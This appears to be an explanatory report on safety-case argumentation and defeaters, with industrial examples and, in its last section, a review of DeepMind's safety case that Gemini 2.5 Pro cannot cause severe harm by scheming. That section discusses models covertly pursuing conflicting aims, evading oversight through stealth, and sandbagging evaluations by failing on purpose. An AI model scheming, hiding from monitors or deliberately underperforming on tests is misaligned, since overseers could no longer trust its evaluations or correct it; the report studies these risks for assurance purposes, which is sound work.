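- A useful claim is true if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, and unsupported if the evidence is neutral. This applies only if the measured claim and the side claim are true. Otherwise the useful claim is unsupported.
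- Any other parent claim is true if its side claim and all its subclaims are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- A defeater that is true or unsupported normally makes the claim it challenges unsupported. A false defeater changes nothing.

Suppose the developers of the ACAS Xu argument have supported every claim or marked it as an assumption, so the top claim is true. A reviewer writes "a turn within these bounds comes too late" and attaches it to the side claim, without doing any calculation. The side claim becomes unsupported, as do its parent, "the advisories keep the aircraft apart", and every claim above that, including the top claim. The claims about the solver and the 42 networks stay true because they are lower in the argument.

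When the reviewer adds the calculation, the defeater's status changes to true, but no other status changes. The developers have to look at the defeater itself to find out what to do next. If it is unsupported, somebody needs to investigate it, and if it is true, the developers need to change the case.

A defeater may call a claim into question without disproving it, so the side claim becomes unsupported rather than false. Likewise, a false subclaim makes its parent unsupported, since the parent might still be true for another reason.

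These rules give a reviewer a lot of power, because one unexplained doubt keeps the case incomplete. They also don't weigh doubts by seriousness, so a doubt about a typing error blocks the top claim as completely as a doubt about relevance. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) contrasts this kind of all-or-nothing effect with methods that express confidence as a number.

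Residual doubts need particular attention because the rules count an accepted doubt as a false defeater, just as if it had been refuted. A top claim marked "true" may therefore rest on doubts that nobody has answered. Somebody can also clear a problem simply by labelling a claim as an assumption or a defeater as "addressed". Each label is supposed to come with a justification, so a reviewer who is short of time could start with those.

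Doubts propagate up the tree but not down, even when the challenge is to the top concretion. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such a challenge means the case may be establishing the wrong claim. Suppose the developers had defined "safe from collision" as "satisfies ϕ3" and a reviewer challenged that definition. Correcting it would make almost everything beneath it unnecessary, but the tool would show only one problem near the top of the tree, and a manager might expect to fix it with an afternoon of rewording.

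A reviewer can fill the gap manually by listing the claims included only because of the disputed definition and setting them aside until someone settles the definition.

### Exploratory and exact defeaters

The defeaters described so far are exploratory, meaning they raise a concern about some part of the argument. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it challenges, so settling one settles the other.

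| If the defeater is | An exploratory defeater makes the challenged claim | An exact defeater makes it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Unsupported | False |
| False | Whatever it was without the defeater | True |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The collisions Bak and Tran found would support an exact defeater to the claim "the advisories keep the aircraft apart", namely "the advisories do not keep the aircraft apart". The claim would then be false. An exact defeater replaces the claim's previous argument, so the tool ignores the earlier support, including ϕ3.

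Exact defeaters also allow eliminative argumentation inside an Assurance 2.0 case, because refuting "the system is unsafe" establishes that it is safe. Refuting an exploratory defeater only returns the case to its state before the defeater was raised.

Bloomfield and colleagues use both kinds in their example of the electrician's new light. The exploratory defeater is that checking the bulb, switch and wiring is not enough, because any of them might soon fail. For the bulb, the exact defeater is that it has a long life. Evidence that it is an LED supports this, so "the bulb will soon wear out" is false. But nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so both the exploratory defeater and the claim that the light is OK remain unsupported.

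The tool cannot check whether two sentences are opposites, so it relies on the user to mark a defeater as exact. A mistake could bring back the original problem. Suppose somebody marked "a turn within the bounds of ϕ3 comes too late" as the exact opposite of "the advisories keep the aircraft apart". If the turn did come in time, the tool would treat the second statement as true, even though ϕ3 covers only a small part of the operating range. Before accepting an exact defeater, a reviewer should check that refuting it would establish the claim.

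### Which defeaters to settle first

All defeaters need an answer eventually, but the order affects how much work the developers waste. Barrett and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, such as those that challenge a reasoning step.
2. Next, take those that would force the largest changes to the argument or the system. Defeaters high in the tree usually come before lower ones, because a change near the top can make the lower ones irrelevant.
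3. Rank the rest by a score.

The score is

(*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) / (*w*₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the defeater is true. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if somebody refuted the defeater. Effort is how hard the defeater would be to settle. All three range from 0 to 1, and each team chooses its own weights, *w*₁ to *w*₃.

The worked example is the argument that a developer could take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The first defeater is that monitoring may miss the attack, since some past attacks went undetected for weeks. The second is that managers may ignore the shutdown procedure because of pressure to keep the system online. The figures are hypothetical, and all the weights are 1.

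| | Monitoring misses the attack | Managers ignore the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The impact figures come from multiplying confidence values up the tree. Refuting the first defeater would raise confidence in the monitoring evidence from 60% to 85%, and confidence in the whole fragment from 17% to 25%. Refuting the second would raise confidence in the fragment only to 20%. The team should therefore investigate the monitoring first.

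Impact hardly affects the scores because its values are much smaller than the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues recognise this and recommend trying different weights. They also suggest that a team with few resources could give effort more weight, but changing the effort weight, *w*₃, multiplies every score by the same amount, so the order stays the same.

The probabilities may not separate the defeaters much either. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini estimate the chances that eight defeaters from a similar argument were true, and seven of the eight averages fell between 62% and 73%. When the probabilities are this close and the impacts are small, the ranking depends mostly on effort, so the defeaters that are easiest to settle come first.

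The formula can therefore put a trivial doubt ahead of a serious one. Suppose a hard question about relevance has a probability of 0.5, an impact of 0.3 and an effort of 0.9, which gives a score of 0.89. A clerical doubt with a probability of 0.1, an impact of 0.01 and an effort of 0.05 scores 2.2. The first step is meant to prevent this by taking doubts about reasoning out of the scoring, but it works only if people recognise those doubts.

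In the worked example, Barrett and colleagues arguably misclassify the doubt about managers. It concerns relevance, because a successful drill may not show what people would do in a real emergency with money at stake. They record that the doubt affects a side claim, but they treat it as no threat to the reasoning and send it on to scoring, where it ranks second. A safer rule would treat any doubt about a side claim as a threat to the reasoning if the side claim is meant to justify applying the evidence to real use.

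The three steps give a sensible order for ACAS Xu. The doubt about late turns challenges a reasoning step, so it comes before the doubts about rounding errors and file versions.

### Deciding when to stop

Bloomfield and Rushby use indefeasibility as the "stopping condition" for both developers and assessors. An argument is indefeasible if the people responsible cannot imagine any credible new information that would change their verdict.

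The idea comes from philosophers' attempts to define knowledge. Rushby explains it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she is right only by luck. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater that she overlooked. In the same way, a collision avoidance system might be safe, but anyone who believed so because of ϕ3 would be right by luck.

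A defeater can itself be defeated. In another of Rushby's examples, witnesses see Tom steal a library book. Tom's mother says that he is away and has an identical twin, which would cast doubt on whether they saw Tom, but she has dementia and there is no twin. An argument can therefore be indefeasible even if people have raised many doubts about it, as long as none of them survives.

Rushby accepts some imperfections in evidence. Testing always leaves some cases out, and he calls this kind of weakness graduated because developers can reduce it by testing more. In noetic defeat, by contrast, something is wrong or missing and the evidence loses its basis, as when the software tested differs from the software in use. Developers should manage graduated weaknesses and eliminate noetic ones. The doubt about late turns is noetic because more work on ϕ3 would not give the aircraft more time.

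This distinction also helps when a less critical system does not justify the full cost. Rushby advises accepting weaker evidence rather than deleting claims from the argument, because a missing claim leaves room for a defeater. The aviation software guideline DO-178C works partly this way. It sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, 69 and 62 for the next two levels, and 26 for the lowest of the four. So a developer with little money could run fewer tests, but would still have to explain why those tests bear on the hazard.

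Even a case that meets the standard is not certain. For critical aircraft software, Rushby aims for at least 90% confidence that the software has no faults, combined with a record of operation without failures. One way to read the 90% is that, of ten systems that passed the same evaluation, at most one would ever have a critical failure.

### Can anyone meet the standard?

In response to the objection that nobody can think of everything, Rushby says that developers can turn this worry into a claim and support it with evidence, as they do with the side claim that a hazard list is complete. A reviewer can then challenge that evidence, but would have nothing to challenge if the developers merely admitted that they may have missed something.

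This is a good reply, but a tired or complacent team will say "we cannot imagine anything" sooner than a careful one. The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, and they might have said it sincerely. The stopping rule therefore means little without a record of who looked for doubts, what methods they used and what they found most recently. If they found a serious defeater last week, it is too early to stop.

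Another objection is that reviewers could keep raising far-fetched doubts for ever. Rushby expects this problem to shrink as the work goes on. When a case is nearly finished, the developers have usually already recorded an answer to any new doubt, or can defeat it quickly. Before investigating a doubt, they should check whether it is relevant and whether it would damage the argument. The danger is that an impatient developer who has just spent months on the proof might dismiss a good doubt, such as "The turn comes too late", as a nuisance.

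The status rules offer some protection against developers who pad their lists with trivial doubts, because refuting a trivial exploratory defeater leaves the claim unchanged. A long list may still impress readers, so Gohar and colleagues suggest in *Defeater Cards* that developers use outside assessors, set formal criteria for when the search is complete, and look for doubts in the system's logs and past failures.

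They also want developers to record why they dismissed a doubt, so that a later reviewer can tell whether the dismissal was justified or just convenient. For ACAS Xu, "not credible" would be a poor entry. "The aircraft are still 30 seconds apart when this advisory appears" would be a proper reason, and a reviewer could see that it is false for ϕ3.

### Reviewers who prefer easy doubts

Developers tend to choose claims that are easy to check, and reviewers may choose doubts in the same way. Confirming a file version is much easier than working out whether a property has anything to do with a collision. Barrett and colleagues recommend taking easy defeaters early, because a team can then settle more of them with the same resources and may find a fatal one sooner. This makes sense for doubts of similar importance, but when importance varies, a team can settle 90% of its list and run out of money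 before it examines relevance.

Barrett and colleagues hope to control bias by having developers argue for safety while challengers look for faults, like the defence and prosecution in a court, so that their biases roughly cancel out. Barrett and colleagues cite a review of a missile defence system in which outsiders discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because they had no wish to confirm that the system was safe. But both sides may prefer easy questions, and a shared bias will not cancel out. A more direct remedy is to require an answer on relevance before anyone works on clerical doubts. The reviewers could also record the time they spend on each defeater, which would show whether they had avoided the hard ones.

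### Assessors who know less than they need to

The stopping rule is weakest when the assessors do not understand the system. They will find it hard to imagine how an argument about it could fail, so they may mistake their own ignorance for evidence that the argument is indefeasible.

Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this problem for conventional systems by requiring "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. By that standard, a system that nobody understands fails before the search for defeaters begins. Rushby acknowledges that machine learning makes the requirement hard to meet because the software's internal structure is opaque. Self-driving cars also face surroundings that their designers cannot fully list in advance. He suggests gathering some of the evidence and completing part of the argument while the system is running.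 This could catch a change in conditions, but somebody still has to decide what to monitor and show that a warning would come in time.

A systematic search can sometimes find failures that assessors haven't imagined. The ACAS Xu networks were opaque too, but Bak and Tran could find collisions by searching backward because they had a simple model of how aircraft move and an exact definition of the accident. For a system with neither, assessors can narrow the claim to conditions they understand, provided that the operator enforces those limits. If the narrower claim would exclude the hazard that prompted the review, they should leave the defeater open and refuse to approve the case.

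## What industrial use has shown

Engineers have used defeaters on commercial products since at least 2018, but outsiders can see little of that work. Safety cases contain trade secrets and lists of known weaknesses, so companies rarely publish them. While compiling their taxonomy, Gohar and colleagues often found partial cases with no recorded doubts. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out in *Safety Cases* that the argument for requiring safety cases rests on theory and "plausible, common-sense arguments". Most published accounts of defeaters come from people who developed the method, make tools for it or had already adopted it.

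### BlackBerry QNX

The most specific account comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other safety-critical products. Between 2010 and 2016, the company prepared six assurance cases for this system, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, its engineers added eliminative argumentation to their GSN diagrams. Hobbs reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019) that they found more than twenty problems the earlier work had missed. They fixed the trivial ones at once. Others required changes to the company's processes, and QNX sent its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, thirteen formal requests, each asking it to accept a plan for fixing a problem over time.

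Hobbs credits a change in the question engineers asked. They used to ask programmers whether they followed a process, and the programmers said yes. Then they began asking whether anyone could think of a time when they had not followed it. Some programmers had long been uneasy about a small lapse but had never had a reason to bring it up.

Hobbs describes three of the problems in detail.

| Doubt | What the engineers found | What they changed | About relevance? |
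|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers do not always publish the results of static analysis with a code change | They did so for the first version, but not always for revised versions | Hobbs does not say | No, the claim about the process was false |
| Customers do not receive the list of safety-related bugs on time | The company sometimes missed its regular date | They added a measure of timeliness to a quarterly management review | No, the claim about the process was false |
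| Fault injection tests do not resemble real random errors | They could not fully remove the doubt | They began making the tests more realistic | Yes |

In fault injection testing, engineers introduce errors to see how a system responds. The operating system could pass every such test and still fail when a different kind of error occurs in a car. This is the clearest published example of a relevance defeater leading a company to change its evidence. Hobbs does not report whether the more realistic tests exposed a fault in the product.

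He also gives a similar hypothetical example. A company claims that its programmers are competent because they have all completed training, and the records prove that they have. But they took the course two years ago, and it concentrated on the programming language C rather than C++. Their training may therefore be weak evidence that they are competent at their current work.

The QNX account compares one product before and after a change of method, and no second team used the old method for comparison. The engineers were also examining the product for the seventh time, and some of the problems may have been new. Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he describes, but says they did not. This is reasonable evidence that the company's earlier reviewers asked the wrong questions, but weaker evidence for the notation, because a reviewer without a diagram could also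 have asked programmers when they last skipped a step.

Until 2018, QNX prepared each argument twice, once in GSN for the auditors and once as a Bayesian network to convince its own safety engineers. It then dropped the Bayesian version. Hobbs calls this a significant saving but gives no hours, so nobody can compare the time the new method takes with the number of problems it found.

### Seven systems and a delayed deployment

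Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy, has probably published more about eliminative argumentation in industry than anyone else. It also develops Socrates, a software tool for building the arguments. Two of its engineers, Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce, described their experience with seven systems in *Eliminative Argumentation for Arguing System Safety* (2020). Four were automotive, two for railways and one for industrial control. The arguments ranged from 14 to 513 elements.

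*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, reports that work as concluding that the method increased confidence in the cases and helped with independent assessment. The paper adds that the complete cases are not public and that the lessons are informal. Increased confidence is also an ambiguous benefit, because a method that is good at exposing faults should sometimes leave people less confident, at least until somebody fixes the system.

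Diemert mentions in a footnote to his dissertation that doubts his team encountered while preparing a case delayed the deployment of a "high-risk piece of infrastructure". This is the largest practical effect anyone has reported. But he does not name the system or describe the doubts, so readers cannot tell whether the doubts concerned relevance or whether the delay prevented any harm.

For the same dissertation, Diemert interviewed 19 practitioners recruited through his professional network. They had worked in system assurance for an average of 16 years. The 12 who had used defeaters generally found them valuable but disagreed about whether to leave answered doubts in the argument. Some worried that leaving them in would invite undue criticism from readers unfamiliar with the method. All 19 had used peer review, and one admitted relying on it "probably more" than was comfortable.

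The practitioners interviewed also described what stops people from assessing confidence in a case by any method. Thirteen named the extra work, twelve named the lack of good guidance, and seven named safety culture, since an assessment may turn up problems that an organisation would rather not pay to fix. No more than two of the 19 had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods.

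These are the views of experienced people, many of whom probably knew the interviewer, and they do not show how many faults each method finds. One participant recalled discovering "something like 25 problems" after trying "eliminative induction". This closely resembles the QNX account and may well describe the same project, so it should not count as a second success.

### The air traffic control example

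Diemert and colleagues took their 2023 example from work on an air traffic management system that Raytheon Canada delivered to Nav Canada, which runs the country's air traffic control. Controllers give each aircraft a code that identifies it on radar. If two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, the software could show one aircraft's altitude as the other's, and controllers could let them fly too close together.

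The claim is that no two aircraft share a code for longer than a tolerable time. One defeater is that an aircraft may arrive from another airspace with a code already in use. The developers answer that the system will detect the duplicate and somebody will resolve it in time. They cite software tests, simulations and an analysis of past field data as evidence that the system will detect duplicates.

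Two further defeaters are that the simulated models may not match the real system and that the simulations may not cover enough operating conditions. Engineers had based the simulation scripts on real operations, which helps with the second doubt, but they had no analysis showing that the scripts covered the known hazardous scenarios. Diemert and colleagues therefore assign low confidence to the coverage, so they cannot be highly confident that the system detects duplicates in time or that it deals with arriving aircraft.

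Both defeaters concern relevance, although the diagram classifies them as undermining. The simulation results may be accurate and still not apply to the real system or to the conditions that matter. Doubt lowered confidence in the claim, as it should. The doubt about whether the models match reality is the more basic one, because a complete set of scenarios would not help if the models were wrong. But Diemert and colleagues left it undeveloped, so it did not contribute to the drop in confidence.

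The example demonstrates a way of writing arguments and was not intended as a trial. Diemert and colleagues chose the defeaters for illustration, left the tolerable time as "X seconds" and reported no change to the system. Two of the four authors had helped invent eliminative argumentation, and the other two work for Critical Systems Labs.

### CERN's machine protection system

The largest public example concerns the Large Hadron Collider, which accelerates two particle beams around a 27-kilometre ring. Viger and colleagues compare a single beam to an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. A stray beam can wreck the machine, so a protection system monitors the ring and must divert the beams into a large graphite block within 400 microseconds of a failure.

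Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student built an assurance case for this system from twelve public documents. The work took about 92 working days, including time to learn how the system works. The case has 506 elements, of which 105 are defeaters. The team sorted the defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them, and three senior CERN experts then corrected the list.

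| How the documents treated the doubt | Team's count | After CERN's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Described the doubt and its safeguards precisely | 13 | 23 |
| Described the doubt, but the safeguards were not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
| Addressed the risk without spelling it out | 24 | 14 |
| Did not explore the scenario | 6 | 3 |
| Left the risk without a safeguard | 9 | 7 |
| Not a significant risk | 3 | 1 |

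The ten defeaters in the "did not explore" and "without a safeguard" rows are the main finding. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, had earlier reported that ten defeaters "expose unmitigated risks" and that CERN experts had confirmed them. Viger and colleagues claim only that the public documents did not detail these ten. For three of them, the experts confirmed only that the doubt was relevant and that those documents described no safeguard. CERN may have dealt with them in documents that the team never saw.

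Neither paper reports a change to the collider. CERN's comments improved the case by correcting claims and adding new evidence and one new defeater. When the team proposed indicators for monitoring the remaining risks, CERN replied that it already tracked them. One would expect this of a mature system whose designers had spent years thinking about how it could fail.

#### Did the team find 94% of the doubts?

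Viger and colleagues report a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.94. Precision is the share of the team's doubts that were genuine, and CERN accepted all 102 that the team had considered relevant. Recall is the share of all genuine doubts that the team found, which was 102 out of 108. CERN identified the other six: two that the team had dismissed, three that it had written as claims and one that was new.

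The recall figure is less impressive than it looks, because the total of 108 includes only the doubts that CERN's experts noticed while reviewing the team's own work. People who read a finished argument tend to think like its writers. A fairer test would have compared the team's list with one that a second team made separately. In the fallacy study by Greenwell and colleagues, two readers who worked separately produced lists with little in common.

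The precision figure counts a doubt as relevant if it describes a significant risk to the machine, and almost any plausible failure of a protection system would qualify. A doubt can therefore count as relevant without exposing a gap between a true claim and the hazard. The team was also less reliable when it rejected doubts than when it accepted them. It dismissed three as insignificant, and CERN disagreed about two of them.

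#### A doubt about abnormal beams

One defeater in the CERN case does expose such a gap. The claim is that the components that receive a diverted beam will absorb it safely. The evidence is that they can withstand the heat of a beam with a normal density of particles. Even if this is true, it does not cover an abnormally dense beam, and the part of the system that absorbs the beam cannot control its density.

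The engineer responsible for that part of the argument could not answer the doubt alone. The team answered it by linking to another part, which explains how the monitoring system checks that the density stays normal. This relevance defeater changed the argument but not the machine. It also made explicit that the argument about the absorbers depends on the monitoring, so if CERN ever changed the monitoring, somebody would know to look at the absorbers again. The team found six such links between parts of the system, all in branches below defeaters. This is the best evidence in the CERN study for what defeaters add, since a separate review of each part could easily have missed the connections.

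#### What the CERN study can show

Viger and colleagues call the cost of the case negligible next to the roughly $200 million that CERN spent on the protection system. Comparing the case with 92 days of ordinary review or standard hazard analysis would be more useful, but they left comparisons with other methods for later work. Rees compares eliminative argumentation with other hazard assessment methods for the same system in *A Discussion and Evaluation of the use of Eliminative Argumentation*. Any comparison on this system alone is limited because its engineers had already documented most of the answers.

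The people involved were not independent either. Critical Systems Labs had audited parts of the protection system for CERN between 2009 and 2012, and used what it had learned. Millet and colleagues thank three CERN engineers for reviewing the case, and all three are co-authors of the later paper. Viger and colleagues acknowledge most of the other limits. They warn that one case may not represent others, and they expect both precision and recall to be lower for a system still under development, when a review could do the most good.

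### Experiments on confirmation bias

None of these accounts includes a control group. Viger and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had measured the benefits of an assurance case on a real, public example. Rohlinger and colleagues reported low agreement between reviewers, but this does not show whether looking for defeaters helps a reviewer find more faults than an ordinary reading does.

The nearest controlled evidence comes from psychology. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had students who strongly favoured or opposed the death penalty read about two studies of whether it deters murder, one with results on each side. Most people in this position find fault with the study they dislike and come away more convinced of their original view. Telling the students to be fair and unbiased did not help, but it did help to tell them to ask themselves whether they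 would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

That question is also useful for testing relevance. Before counting the proof of ϕ3 as evidence of safety, a developer could ask what a counterexample would have meant. Katz and colleagues judged the failures of ϕ2 acceptable, which suggests that a counterexample to ϕ3 might have been accepted too. If so, the proof of ϕ3 should not count as evidence that the system is safe.

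A pre-mortem is a similar exercise for plans, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic, using either a pre-mortem or another method, such as listing pros and cons. The pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan the most. That is an improvement only if they had been overconfident, and the experiment did not test whether they had found the plan's real faults.

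Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain imaginary events that either had certainly happened or only might happen. People explained the certain events at greater length, but nobody could check whether the explanations were correct, because the events weren't real. Even so, managers often read that imagining a failure in advance makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it, a figure that goes back to this study.

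Asking for too many doubts can do harm. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to list ways in which a past event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten found it hard and concluded that the actual outcome had been more or less inevitable. A team that must produce a quota of defeaters could likewise take its difficulty in finding them as a sign that the argument is strong. The stopping rule in Assurance 2.0 is open to the same error.

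These experiments support the general idea of asking people why they might be wrong, but they are much weaker evidence of how many faults a safety engineer would find. The participants mostly judged unfamiliar material in a single session, with no career or budget at stake. An engineer knows far more about the system, so should raise better doubts, but also has more reason to want the argument to succeed.

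### When review changes nothing

A review can also fail because nobody will act on what it finds, or because it could not have found anything important. Rae, McDermid and colleagues (2014) call the second problem "probative blindness", in which a team feels reassured by a safety activity that could not have changed anyone's belief about whether the system is safe. The Nimrod safety case fits this description because the people preparing it thought they already knew whether the aircraft was safe.

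The idea is close to Good's measure, applied to the review instead of the evidence. If reviewers would approve an unsafe system as readily as a safe one, their approval is no evidence that the system is safe, however many hours they spend on the review. An organisation can check for this in its own records. If a hundred reviews have never delayed a release, restricted a system's use or led to a redesign, either every system was safe as submitted or the reviews could not have stopped an unsafe one. Planting a few known faults in a safety case and checking whether reviewers find them would help show which explanation is right.

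*Audit Masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examined what organisations do after safety audits. Most corrective actions changed paperwork, such as a form or a procedure, and few dealt directly with the hazards that hurt people. Paperwork can matter, because a wrong procedure can kill somebody. But auditors and managers both have a reason to prefer findings about paperwork, because an auditor can easily check whether a document is complete and a manager can easily close the resulting action. The same preference leads developers to prove convenient properties.

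The QNX results look more modest by this measure. Of the three problems Hobbs describes, one concerned the publication of analysis results and another the timing of a bulletin. The thirteen requests to the certifier concerned compliance with paragraphs of a safety standard. Hobbs says the engineers also found faults in the software's design and implementation, which would be more important, but he describes none of them. Only the doubt about fault injection clearly led to better evidence about how the product behaves.

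Defeaters do not prevent this drift towards paperwork, because a team can raise many that concern only missing signatures. *Defeater Cards* describes current practice as ad hoc and hard to review, so the drift is difficult for outsiders to see. A simple remedy is to record whether each confirmed defeater changed the system, the limits on its use, the evidence, the argument or only a document. If nearly all of them changed only a document, the reviewers should go back to the list of hazards and ask which ones the review has made less likely.

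## Reviews of frontier AI safety cases

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun writing safety cases, and outsiders have begun reviewing them. The evidence in these cases comes largely from tests of a model's behavior, so a reviewer has to work out how the test results relate to the feared harm. In April 2026, a team using Assurance 2.0 published a review of Google DeepMind's safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming.

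### DeepMind's argument

An AI system is scheming if it covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's intentions. It is very hard to prove that a model has no such aims. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at DeepMind therefore argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm even if it had them.

Their argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to reason about oneself and one's surroundings, including how the developer is using the model. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

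1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm.

In symbols:

harm ⇒ stealth ∧ awareness

¬stealth ∨ ¬awareness

∴ ¬harm

The argument is logically valid. DeepMind supported the first premise with published work and a comparison with human employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need similar skill to do either. It supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, on which the model did poorly.

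The first premise connects the tests to the hazard. If it is false, a model could fail all 16 tests and still cause severe harm. In the ACAS Xu argument, the side claim that ordering a turn is enough to prevent a collision served the same purpose.

### How the reviewers worked

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) studied whether an outside review is worth doing and how to do one well. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. Robin Bloomfield helped invent Assurance 2.0, so the paper's favourable view of that method is not independent.

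The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Mary Phuong, the lead author of the original paper, clarified the intended top claim before they started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then examined the case's scope and logic. Two members each took one branch of the argument, listed defeaters and criticised each other's lists. Others looked for counterexamples, read the sources DeepMind cited and weighed the test results. Finally, the team built three counter-cases.

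The reviewers had to supply several things that a developer would normally provide. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also had to draw their own model of the deployed system and judge how much rigour the case needed. They decided it needed a great deal, because the possible harm was severe, many people might be exposed to it, and nobody could be sure of controlling it.

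The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson. This is a good defence against the developer's confirmation bias, but it biases the reviewers towards finding fault, and a team that looks only for faults doesn't learn how often it would reject a sound argument.

### What failing the tests shows

The reviewers graded how far each group of tests confirmed DeepMind's claims, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They gave no numerical estimates in their main findings because these would have been subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was over what the tests measured.

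| Ability | What the tests show directly | Support | What the safety case needs | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate | It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| Situational awareness | Current models do not reliably behave in the specific ways these tests look for | Moderate | They lack the basic awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

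This gap between a measured claim and a useful one is somewhere most readers would not look. Someone who doubted the results could ask DeepMind to rerun the tests, but that could improve only the left half of the table.

The left half is also much weaker evidence for its claim than the proof was for ϕ3. DeepMind acknowledged that it had few human scores to compare with the model's stealth results, and that those scores were noisy. It also said the model might have scored low because of poor elicitation, meaning that the testers failed to get it to do its best. The reviewers added that the pass mark for situational awareness was arbitrary.

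The right half depends on whether the tasks resemble real situations. DeepMind had raised this doubt too, noting that the tests might be too hard or too specific. In an inability case the developer wants the model to fail, so the problem is a test that is too hard, whereas in most safety cases it is a test so easy that an unsafe system would pass. A model might fail a very difficult test of stealth and still have all the stealth it would need in practice. A developer who wants reassurance therefore has a reason to prefer hard tests, and choosing them also looks rigorous.

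The reviewers also thought that DeepMind had fewer separate pieces of evidence than the number of tests suggests. They described the situational awareness tests as narrow because the tests all look for one kind of behaviour, in which a model works out its situation and removes a constraint. They also found the stealth tests less independent of each other than they appear. If several tests share a weakness, a model's failure on all of them provides little more evidence than its failure on one.

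In both groups of tests, a model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind had mentioned this possibility, but the reviewers pointed out that the company had not ruled it out. A model with very little situational awareness would fail these tests, but so might one with enough awareness to recognise a test and a motive to fail it. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence of inability than high scores would be of ability, since a model cannot easily succeed at a task that is beyond it.

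The reviewers demanded a "proof" that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not sandbagged, though they did not claim that it had. This demand is stricter than Assurance 2.0, which lets a developer accept a residual doubt after assessing its risk. But DeepMind had published no such assessment.

### One component out of eleven

DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself. In deployment, other software gives the model instructions and background information, stores its memory, connects it to tools and monitors its actions, while people assign its work and check the results. The model is one of eleven components in the reviewers' diagram of a deployed system.

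The other components can make the whole system safer or more dangerous. Monitoring may catch the model's mistakes, but the model's instructions may also state where it is, so that it doesn't have to work this out. The reviewers therefore argued that a deployed system could have more situational awareness than the tests of the model revealed.

The ACAS Xu collisions also appeared only when Bak and Tran analysed the networks and the aircraft together. Bak and Tran had equations for how the aircraft moved, but nobody has comparable equations for an office full of people and software, so the reviewers could say that the deployed system might behave differently from the model but could not calculate how.

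The reviewers recommended testing the whole system or narrowing the claim to the part DeepMind had tested. A claim about the model alone would be easier to support but would give little information about the risk of using the model.

### Whether severe harm requires stealth

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues checked the support for the first premise, because better tests would not help if it were false. DeepMind described the support for the situational awareness requirement as expert consensus, citing Cotra (2022) and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024). The reviewers concluded that these works show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that a model needs a "basic" level of it to cause severe harm.

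The stealth requirement rests on the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat model, worked examples or data in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing the model with human employees, which they called an "intuitive analogy".

They then offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with the necessary access made a change without needing to hide it, and the usual controls failed to stop it.

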